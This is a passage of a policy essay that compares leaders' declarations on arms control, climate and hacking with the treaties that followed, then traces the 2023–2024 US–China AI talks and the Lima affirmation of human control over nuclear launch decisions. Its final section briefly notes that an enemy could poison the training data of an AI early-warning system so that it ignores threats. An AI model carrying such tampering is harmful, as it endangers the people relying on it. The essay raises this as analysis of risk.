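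Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had an easier task in 2009, because they were replacing a treaty that already worked, START, which was due to expire that December. In their *Joint Statement by Dmitriy A. Medvedev, President of the Russian Federation, and Barack Obama* (2009), they told their negotiators to produce a "new, comprehensive, legally binding agreement" before then. The limits were to be lower than those in a 2002 treaty, and the verification measures would draw on experience with START. They also asked for a progress report by July.

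That month they published target ranges in their *Joint Understanding by President Barack H. Obama and President Dmitry A. Medvedev* (2009). Each country would keep 500 to 1,100 missiles and bombers and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads. The range for missiles and bombers was so wide that the main bargaining over them was clearly still to come. On December 4, with START about to expire and no successor ready, Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working together in the spirit of the treaty. They signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011.

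In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* of November 12, 2014, Obama and Xi undertook to work for a climate agreement "with legal force" at a UN conference in Paris the following year. Other governments had set that deadline. The United States also announced that it intended to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China announced that it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. The conference adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, both countries joined the following September, and it entered into force in November 2016.

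The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) credits American and Chinese leadership with a major part in the Paris Agreement. This is plausible, since the two countries were the largest emitters and each had used the other's inaction as a reason to hold back. But the negotiation was already under way when Obama and Xi made their declaration. Governments had decided at a UN conference in Durban in 2011 to finish an agreement by 2015, and Obama and Xi took their wording on its legal form from that decision. Their declaration probably made success in Paris more likely.

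The Paris Agreement was also easier to join because it requires little. Each country must submit a target and report on its progress, but has no legal obligation to meet the target. The targets that Obama and Xi had announced therefore never became legally binding. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

### The pledge on HFCs

Obama and Xi had made a narrower climate pledge in June 2013 at Sunnylands, California. They agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), potent greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing an amendment for this purpose for four years, according to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013). In September, the presidents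 backed a contact group to consider an amendment and how to pay for the change, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013).

In October 2016 nearly 200 countries adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda. They committed to cutting the production and consumption of HFCs by more than 80 percent over 30 years, according to The American Presidency Project's *Nearly 200 Countries Reach a Global Deal to Phase Down Potent Greenhouse Gases*. China ratified it only in 2021 and the United States in 2022, so the pledge fails the five-year test. It still achieved more in substance than the climate declaration, because the Kigali cuts are binding and Obama and Xi had turned an American proposal into one that China also supported.

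### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), Obama and Xi renounced the hacking of intellectual property for commercial gain in September 2015 and agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year. The ministers were to review how each side handled requests for help with investigations, but had no instructions to negotiate binding limits on espionage.

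Burke (2021) writes in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm Against Commercial IP Theft* that no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between hacking for profit and hacking for national security. Xi was under pressure because Washington was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Two months later the G20 leaders adopted almost identical wording, also as a political commitment. A US–China trade agreement signed in January 2020 required China to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade secret theft, but that provision covered liability under Chinese law, not spying by either state.

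The evidence on whether China kept its promise comes mostly from American companies and officials. The most detailed early study is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye. It examined 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. The break-ins became less frequent from mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. After the visit, 13 groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

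FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. In May 2014, just before the decline began, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with economic espionage. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and it may have missed stealthier hackers. But by its dates, the decline began before the promise, so the promise probably wasn't the main cause.

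Three years after Obama and Xi's promise, American counterintelligence officials still saw less Chinese hacking than before it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) reported that most of the Chinese operations detected against private industry targeted defence contractors or technology and communications firms that served governments and businesses. A government that breaks into a defence contractor can call it ordinary military espionage, which the promise did not cover. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, argued that such ambiguities made violations difficult to demonstrate.

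By the end of 2018 the American and British governments were openly accusing China of breaking its promises. The US Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies that run other firms' computer systems, and alleged that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The victims ranged from banks to mining companies, in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain, which had obtained a similar promise from China in 2015, made the same complaint in *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*.

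Burke offers several explanations. China may never have meant to comply for long, or Xi may have regarded the promise as a personal one to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. The presidents had also failed to define the line between commercial espionage and national security, which matters for technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Trump administration blurred that line further by describing economic security as national security. The two governments never turned the promise into law, though it may have reinforced a decline that had other causes.

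### Clinton and Jiang in 1998, Trump and Kim in 2018

On June 27, 1998, Clinton and Jiang announced in Beijing that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) lists this agreement first. Critics objected that nobody could verify the promise and that either country could retarget its missiles within minutes, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. China had previously insisted that the United States also promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Clinton refused, but Jiang agreed anyway, which was probably easier because the promise constrained him so little.

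The same day, Clinton and Jiang issued a statement on biological weapons that looked more promising. The 1972 convention banning these weapons has no inspection system, and negotiators in Geneva were already drafting a protocol to add one. In *Clinton, Jiang Strongly Support Biological Weapons Convention* (1998), the presidents backed "a practical and effective compliance mechanism" and called for an early conclusion to the talks. Clinton's endorsement did not bind his successor, George W. Bush, whose administration rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiation collapsed.

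Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018. In The White House's *Joint Statement of President Donald J. Trump of the United States* (2018), Trump committed to security guarantees, and Kim to "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". They also promised further negotiations, but did not say what North Korea would dismantle or when. Their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, failed over those questions. Kim wanted sanctions relief in return for closing only part of his nuclear programme. Lower-level talks failed that October. North Korea has kept its weapons, and in 2022 it passed a law on their use that Kim said made its nuclear status irreversible.

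### The 1985 sentence in 2021 and 2022

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on June 16, 2021, and reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence on nuclear war. Dozens of nuclear experts and former officials had urged them to repeat it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*. The White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021) also announced a "deliberate and robust" dialogue to "lay the groundwork for future arms control". Reagan and Gorbachev had used the sentence in 1985 while instructing negotiators who were already discussing particular missiles. Biden and Putin had no such negotiation under way, and they didn't name a weapon to limit or a date.

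The Arms Control Association noted that the two governments seemed to have different priorities for the dialogue. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted to discuss what might come after New START, among other nuclear issues. Biden made a modest case for the talks, arguing that the two countries should cooperate where they could despite their disagreements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress. The year's only binding step in arms control, a five-year extension of New START, had come in February, four months before the summit.

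US and Russian officials met in July and September 2021 and set up two working groups. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and the United States suspended the talks. A year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The treaty expired in February 2026 without an agreed replacement.

The leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States issued the sentence together on January 3, 2022. They added that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at each other or any other state. Clinton and Jiang had promised not to target each other's countries 24 years earlier, and the commitment was still only a declaration. The five leaders had an immediate reason to sound reassuring, because a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been due to open the next day until the pandemic delayed it. Countries without nuclear weapons regularly complain at these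 conferences about slow disarmament. The five expressed a general wish for progress on disarmament but announced no negotiations. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert.

The dialogue might have made progress if the war had not cut it short. The Arms Control Association had described the 2021 announcement as the first step in what could be a long process, after more than a decade of deadlock, and eight months was too short a time to judge it. But forecasters have to allow for such shocks, since the invasion of Afghanistan had stopped SALT II in much the same way. The officials had also not started negotiating a treaty when the war began. Leaders have used the same sentence both with and without a treaty in prospect, so its reappearance is weak evidence about whether one is coming.

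### Agreements that no declaration announced

Governments have also reached binding agreements without a prior declaration by their leaders. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. No statement by the two countries' leaders started the talks on the problem, which Washington proposed in 1968. Naval officers did most of the negotiating, in two rounds in 1971 and 1972, and the resulting Incidents at Sea Agreement forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. Navy secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it during Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972. The introduction to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, lists it with the ABM Treaty among the summit's documents.

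The convention on biological weapons began with Nixon's decision in November 1969 to renounce American biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. The convention opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union joined, but then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. This binding treaty restrained the Soviet Union less than the unratified SALT II did.

China and the United States signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998 with aims similar to those of the 1972 naval agreement. It provided for annual meetings on safety at sea and in the air but set no rules of conduct for ships or aircraft. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot.

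### Talks, an object and a deadline

In four of the eleven declarations, leaders named talks, an object and a deadline. Three of these led to a binding agreement within five years, and the fourth, Vladivostok, led to a treaty that was signed but did not become binding. None of the other seven led to a binding agreement within five years, although the pledge on HFCs did later. The promises on targeting and hacking named an object, but that was not enough by itself. Trump and Kim named both talks and an object, but the object was so vague that their negotiators could not agree on what to dismantle.

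This pattern is neater than it should be, because anyone sorting the cases already knows how they ended. For instance, the Montreal Protocol counts here as talks because governments were already considering an amendment on HFCs, while the 2021 dialogue does not because the Russians and Americans had no draft treaty before them. A deadline is not essential, since Geneva had only a call for early progress. Details do not guarantee success either. In March 1997 Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, agreed in Helsinki on talks for a START III treaty that would cut each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. The talks were to begin once START II, an earlier treaty, entered into force, but it never did, and no START III treaty was concluded.

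Naming these things probably didn't cause the agreements, either. Nixon could announce a plan because Kissinger had negotiated it in private. Obama and Medvedev had an expiring treaty to replace, and Obama and Xi had a UN conference to prepare for. Leaders tend to be specific when officials have already settled much of the substance, so specific wording is a useful sign of progress even if it achieves nothing itself. The deadlines had limited force, since negotiators missed all of them except the one for Paris.

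The three successful declarations also led to agreements quickly. Governments signed or adopted each agreement within about thirteen months, and it was in force within two years, while the leaders who had made the declaration were still in office. The Geneva statement took somewhat longer, but Reagan and Gorbachev were also still in power when the INF Treaty took effect. SALT II and the protocol on biological weapons both passed to a new American president, with different results. Trump and Kim both stayed in office for more than two years after Singapore without reaching an agreement, so continuity of leadership was not sufficient.

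### The US–China cases

Six of the eleven declarations involved both the United States and China, counting the one by the five nuclear powers. Only the climate declaration succeeded within five years, and the pledge on HFCs took nine. Both resulting agreements were multilateral, and in both cases the two presidents joined a process that other governments were already running. The four declarations on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and hacking led to no binding agreement. The two countries belong to several multilateral arms control treaties, but they have never concluded a bilateral treaty limiting either side's weapons.

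Six cases are too few to establish a rule about US–China relations, and they are not independent. Obama and Xi made three of the declarations, and Clinton and Jiang made two on the same day. The US–Russian cases come mostly from arms control, where the two countries had decades of practice and roughly equal arsenals.

The full set is also small and hand-picked, and it probably leaves out more failures than successes. The count depends on what is included. Excluding the Paris Agreement because its emissions targets are not binding leaves only two successes among the eleven declarations. Adding Helsinki would make it three of twelve.

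## The promise of talks at Woodside in 2023 and the single meeting in Geneva in 2024

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, they agreed to hold government talks on AI but did not say what the talks should produce or by when. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and held no second round while Biden was president. Earlier declarations as vague as this one had not led to binding agreements within five years, so there was little reason to expect one this time.

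### How AI reached the presidents' agenda

Developers train advanced AI models on specialized chips, and American companies design the best ones. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips and of equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, then offered Chinese customers slightly weaker versions that the rules still allowed. In October 2023, a month before the Woodside summit, the department tightened the rules to cover those too. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Biden at the summit that export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

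The Biden administration was more interested in the dangers of AI, and there were signs that Beijing would discuss those too. In October 2023 China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to be more secure and controllable. On November 1 and 2 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. China attended and signed the resulting declaration alongside the United States, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) recounts. The signatories acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they took on no obligations. The declaration came from more than two dozen governments, not from the two presidents.

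Days before Woodside, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the presidents would promise much more than talks. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited unnamed sources who said the two would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control of nuclear warheads.

Other journalists doubted that there would be a pledge. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that he would be "shocked" by one. He had heard that the two sides might set up a working group, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about American technology controls. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* predicted much the same. The US ambassador to APEC, the Pacific economic forum whose annual meeting had brought Xi to California, told reporters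 that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

The doubters had good grounds, several of which appear in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). Earlier in November, the United States had voted for a UN resolution that only asked the secretary-general to collect views on autonomous weapons, and China had abstained. China also defined an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can supervise or switch off after launch. Almost no military wants such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would have required China to give up very little.

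Even the nuclear half of the pledge was harder to agree on than it looked. In February 2023 the US State Department published a political declaration on military AI that included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By November American officials had removed the promise because other governments thought the subject needed more discussion and might have refused to sign. Joe Wang, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, nevertheless called human control over nuclear weapons "the lowest-hanging fruit" for Washington and Beijing.

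Biden and Xi announced no pledge on weapons at Woodside. The newspaper's sources may still have known of a real proposal, since Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons a year later, in Lima.

### What the presidents promised

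Biden and Xi issued no joint statement at Woodside. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) with the Chinese ministry's account on three subjects.

| Subject | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Both presidents saw a need for government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" | The presidents agreed to promote dialogue and cooperation, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI" |
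| Military communication | The leaders welcomed the return of high-level contacts and two existing series of talks; theatre commanders would resume telephone calls | The presidents agreed to resume the same contacts "on the basis of equality and respect" |
| Illegal drugs | The leaders welcomed renewed cooperation against drugs such as fentanyl, and a working group | The presidents agreed to set up a working group |

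On AI, the two accounts agree only that there would be talks. The White House said the talks were meant to reduce risk and improve safety. The Chinese ministry presented AI as a field for cooperation, along with trade, agriculture and climate change, and did not mention its risks. Neither government said who would attend the talks, how often they would be held or when they would start. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, called the agreement a "modest deliverable".

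Xinhua, the state news agency, gave the talks a separate dispatch, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), so Beijing was not trying to play them down. The accounts therefore differed over what the talks were for, and this difference came up again in Geneva.

Biden went further when he spoke to the press. He listed AI third among the summit's results, after fentanyl and military communication, and said experts would discuss "risk and safety issues". He also suggested the process would help determine which uses of AI were dangerous and which were acceptable, a substantial task that neither government put in writing.

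### How the other Woodside promises fared

The same presidents made all three promises on the same day, so a change of leader or a general worsening of relations cannot explain the differences in what followed.

China had cut off the military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Every channel that the presidents had named at Woodside was working again within ten months of their summit. Defence officials held policy talks in Washington in January 2024 and talks on safety at sea in Hawaii in April. The two defence ministers met in Singapore in May, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. Theatre commanders, who run forces across a region, spoke by telephone in September.

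The working group on drugs first met in January 2024. By the time the presidents met in Lima that November, China had placed 55 synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under legal control, which Biden welcomed, according to the White House account of the meeting. In return, the United States had lifted trade restrictions on a forensic institute belonging to China's police just after Woodside. Beijing had called those restrictions an obstacle to cooperation on drugs.

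The two governments held one meeting on AI, in Geneva, six months after promising talks at Woodside. In late April 2024, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) found that they had made little progress even in defining the working group. They kept their promise in the literal sense, because they had promised only talks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI talks, because the AI officials had no earlier talks to resume and no agreed task. Military officers were reviving meetings that had run for years, and drug officials had the obvious task of deciding which chemicals to control. The closest parallel may be the consultations on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, which had restarted days before Woodside. The White House listed them among the contacts that would continue, but China suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales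 to Taiwan.

### The meeting in Geneva

The AI talks lasted seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, also sent officials.

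Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Both governments published this list. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, has an English translation of the Chinese version.

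American officials had limited the scope of the Geneva talks in advance. One told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and would not aim at "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported that an official also said Washington would not collaborate on research and that its technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Another told The Washington Post that the focus was "how both sides define risk and safety".

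The Chinese delegation had other aims. According to China-US Focus, it tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology exports. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing also hoped to gain insight and influence, and to appear as a responsible power with a leading role in international governance. China could achieve those aims just by attending.

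Afterwards each government published its own statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the Americans had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). It did not specify the misuse, as the Star Tribune's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* pointed out. Geopolitechs guessed that the concerns were about surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

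The Chinese foreign ministry's department wrote on social media that China had called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and had protested against American "restrictions and pressure". It added that both sides recognized the risks and opportunities of AI and had reaffirmed that they would carry out what Xi and Biden had agreed. Apart from saying that the two sides had exchanged views, the White House described only American positions. It stressed the need to keep lines of communication open, but neither government announced a date for another round.

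The officials probably agreed on more than they published. The Japan Times reported that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. This may be why *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes Geneva as a meeting about military AI. That description is hard to reconcile with the scope American officials had announced, or with the published lists of participants, which include neither country's defence ministry.

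The two governments seem to have found the meeting useful, since, according to Beijing, they agreed in August to hold another. Both also called it constructive, but diplomats often say that about meetings that achieve nothing. Geopolitechs called Geneva a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but considered it a success that two rivals could discuss AI calmly at all. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the meeting with producing the Lima affirmation. The report of a shared concern about nuclear war makes that plausible. But the idea of human control over nuclear weapons had circulated in Washington before Woodside, so the presidents might have reached the same wording without Geneva.

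Later American assessments are less favorable. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the bilateral discussions modest and treats Lima as the main advance. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* concluded that recent engagement between the two countries had yielded "little other than frustration".

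### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China were more accommodating to each other at the UN in New York. On March 21, 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. On July 1, with American support, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote, though any member could have requested one.

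The resolutions reflected the positions each side took in Geneva. The American one emphasized safety and human rights. The Chinese one emphasized access for poorer countries and called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which echoed Xi's demand at Woodside for "an equal, fair and nondiscriminatory environment for Chinese businesses". Accepting that phrase did not commit the United States to changing its export controls.

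Each country could easily let the other's text pass, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and both of these covered only non-military AI. The resolutions are still the clearest case in 2024 of the two governments accepting the same words about AI, and the General Assembly was a forum where each could also win credit with other countries. But it was not working towards a treaty, unlike the climate talks that Obama and Xi had backed. In its Geneva statement, the White House spoke of building "global consensus", and Geopolitechs noted that the Americans seemed reluctant to use words such as "rules" or "standards".

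### Why no second round took place

On August 27 and 28, 2024, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, near Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Both governments also reported plans for a call between theatre commanders, which took place within two weeks. The second round of AI talks had not happened when Biden left office in January 2025.

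Many American analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account and say that the discussion turned to politics and trade as a result. Geopolitechs noted in 2024 that China had put its North America department in charge rather than its arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI. This suggested that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington.

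The participant lists make the contrast look less sharp. Four Chinese bodies responsible for technology or industry attended, although they may have sent generalists. Chhabra and Center were national security officials. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Singer, arguing that both governments relied on generalists and that neither had an institution with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. It gives this as the main reason the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president in 2025.

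Whichever account is right, poor staffing explains why the first meeting was frustrating better than it explains why there was no second, because the two sides had eight months to change their delegations.

Chip controls were a deeper problem, because China wanted relief from them and the United States refused to discuss it. Singer notes that in 2024 Washington rejected the idea of "chips for safety", which meant easing the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Chinese state media complained openly about the US position, and the headline of Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) stated that American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation. If Beijing could not get what it most wanted from the talks, it had less reason to resume them quickly.

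But the controls were already in force when China agreed to the talks at Woodside, when it came to Geneva and when it reported agreement on a second round. They also didn't stop Xi from joining Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons. The dispute may have made the talks less valuable to China without making them impossible.

The American election also gave Chinese officials reason to wait to see who would be president. When Sullivan and Wang met in August, it was ten weeks away, and Biden had already dropped out of the race. Geopolitechs had reported in May that Chinese officials and companies had little confidence in American regulation of AI, which rested on voluntary commitments by companies and on an executive order that might not outlast the election. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. But the election does not explain the three months between Geneva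 and the August meeting, and it did not prevent the commanders' call or the Lima affirmation, which came after Trump had won.

Low expectations probably did as much damage as any of these. After Woodside, ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* predicted that "turning on and off working groups" would bring no breakthroughs. The American officials who prepared for Geneva sought only an exchange of views, which they completed in a day. They then had no draft to finish and no dispute that another session might settle. The negotiators of 1985, by contrast, already had competing proposals to resolve.

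Such modest aims were defensible for a first meeting between governments that distrusted each other. MacCarthy and Schonander still recommend that the two countries regularly exchange technical practices rather than negotiate, and think they should not seek a binding treaty. But a regular exchange needs a schedule, and Biden and Xi had never set one. The two governments did not agree to another official dialogue on AI until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, two years after Geneva.

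## Lima, November 2024: human control over the use of nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round of the AI talks had still not taken place. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made one on its own either.

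### The wording on each side

According to the White House readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China published two accounts in English. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024), has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

The two governments' accounts differed more over the sentences around the nuclear clause. According to the White House, the leaders also saw a need to address the risks of AI systems, to improve AI safety and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout, published first, left out all three points and kept only international cooperation and "AI for good for all". So did the Chinese-language version that Han and Yang wrote for Xinhua, which put the nuclear clause at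 the end of a sentence about AI governance. A few hours later the ministry posted a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included the missing points in words close to the American ones. Beijing had therefore accepted them, although anyone who read only the main readout would have concluded otherwise.

Biden and Xi issued no joint statement, but their officials had probably negotiated the nuclear sentence, because both governments used the same ten words. When a reporter suggested this, Sullivan did not deny it, replying, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside." The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered the sentence the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

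The sentence does not mention AI, so only its place in a paragraph about AI shows what kind of control the presidents had in mind. They affirmed a "need", which is weaker than promising to act. Neither readout defines human control.

### How the idea reached Lima

The principle was already American policy. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the US Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A few months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) describes the three countries' commitment as being to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing"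 decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The United States wanted China and Russia to make the same promise. American officials had removed it from their declaration on military AI in 2023 to get more countries to sign, but they kept raising it with Beijing. In May 2024, less than two weeks before the AI talks in Geneva, the State Department official Paul Dean told journalists that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* quotes him calling it "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, the White House disclosed that China had refused to commit.

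China had another opportunity to endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons in September 2024, when 96 countries sent representatives to a summit in Seoul on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action" called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of these weapons, Fortune (2024) reported. The United States and 60 other countries endorsed it. China and 29 others did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" a year earlier at the first such summit, in The Hague, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

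Two months after Seoul, Xi agreed to the sentence in Lima. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* says China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months before that. Neither government has explained publicly what changed. When a reporter asked Sullivan about China's refusal in Seoul, he said he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making.

China may have agreed in Lima after declining to sign in Seoul partly because the wording was narrower. In Seoul, the Americans asked for human control of all the actions that lead to a nuclear strike, and the blueprint also covered military AI in general. In Lima, they asked only for human control of the decision to strike. Xi, who chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, had no obvious reason to hand that decision to software. China may also have preferred giving its word directly to the United States, as an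 equal, to signing a text that other governments had written.

The Geneva talks may have helped too. The White House presented the Lima points as "building on" the two countries' dialogue on AI, and the second Chinese text introduced them with "on this basis". Diplomats like to show that earlier meetings were worthwhile, so these phrases are only modest evidence that the Geneva meeting led to the agreement.

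### From satellite to launch

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on a chain of people and equipment, which specialists call nuclear command, control and communications. In a suspected attack, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track objects in flight. An early-warning centre combines these signals and judges whether they come from missiles, and analysts estimate where the missiles will land. Advisers then brief the leader and present a short list of responses. If the leader decides to strike, officers check that the order is genuine and pass it to the launch crews. A missile fired from one continent at another arrives in about half an hour, so the leader may have only minutes to decide.

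The Lima affirmation by Biden and Xi applies to the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not prevent either country from using AI to interpret satellite data, judge whether an attack is real or rank the leader's options. It also does not clearly cover later steps, such as sending the order or guiding a missile to its target.

The earlier steps matter because a leader who keeps full control of the decision may still act on a false report. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. If he had passed the warning on and his superiors had ordered a strike, humans would have made every decision.

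AI could make such mistakes harder to catch, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Developers have few real nuclear crises on which to train a warning system, so one that does well in simulations may fail in an emergency. An enemy could tamper with the training data to make the system ignore certain threats, and its owners might not notice until a crisis. Officers under pressure may also trust a computer's recommendation too readily because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

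But AI could make some of these steps safer. Better software might have recognized the sunlight in 1983. In a 2025 UN debate, India's delegate suggested that AI could improve nuclear command systems, and Switzerland's delegate suggested that it might help reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). A government that believed AI could bring these benefits would have good reason to keep the promise narrow.

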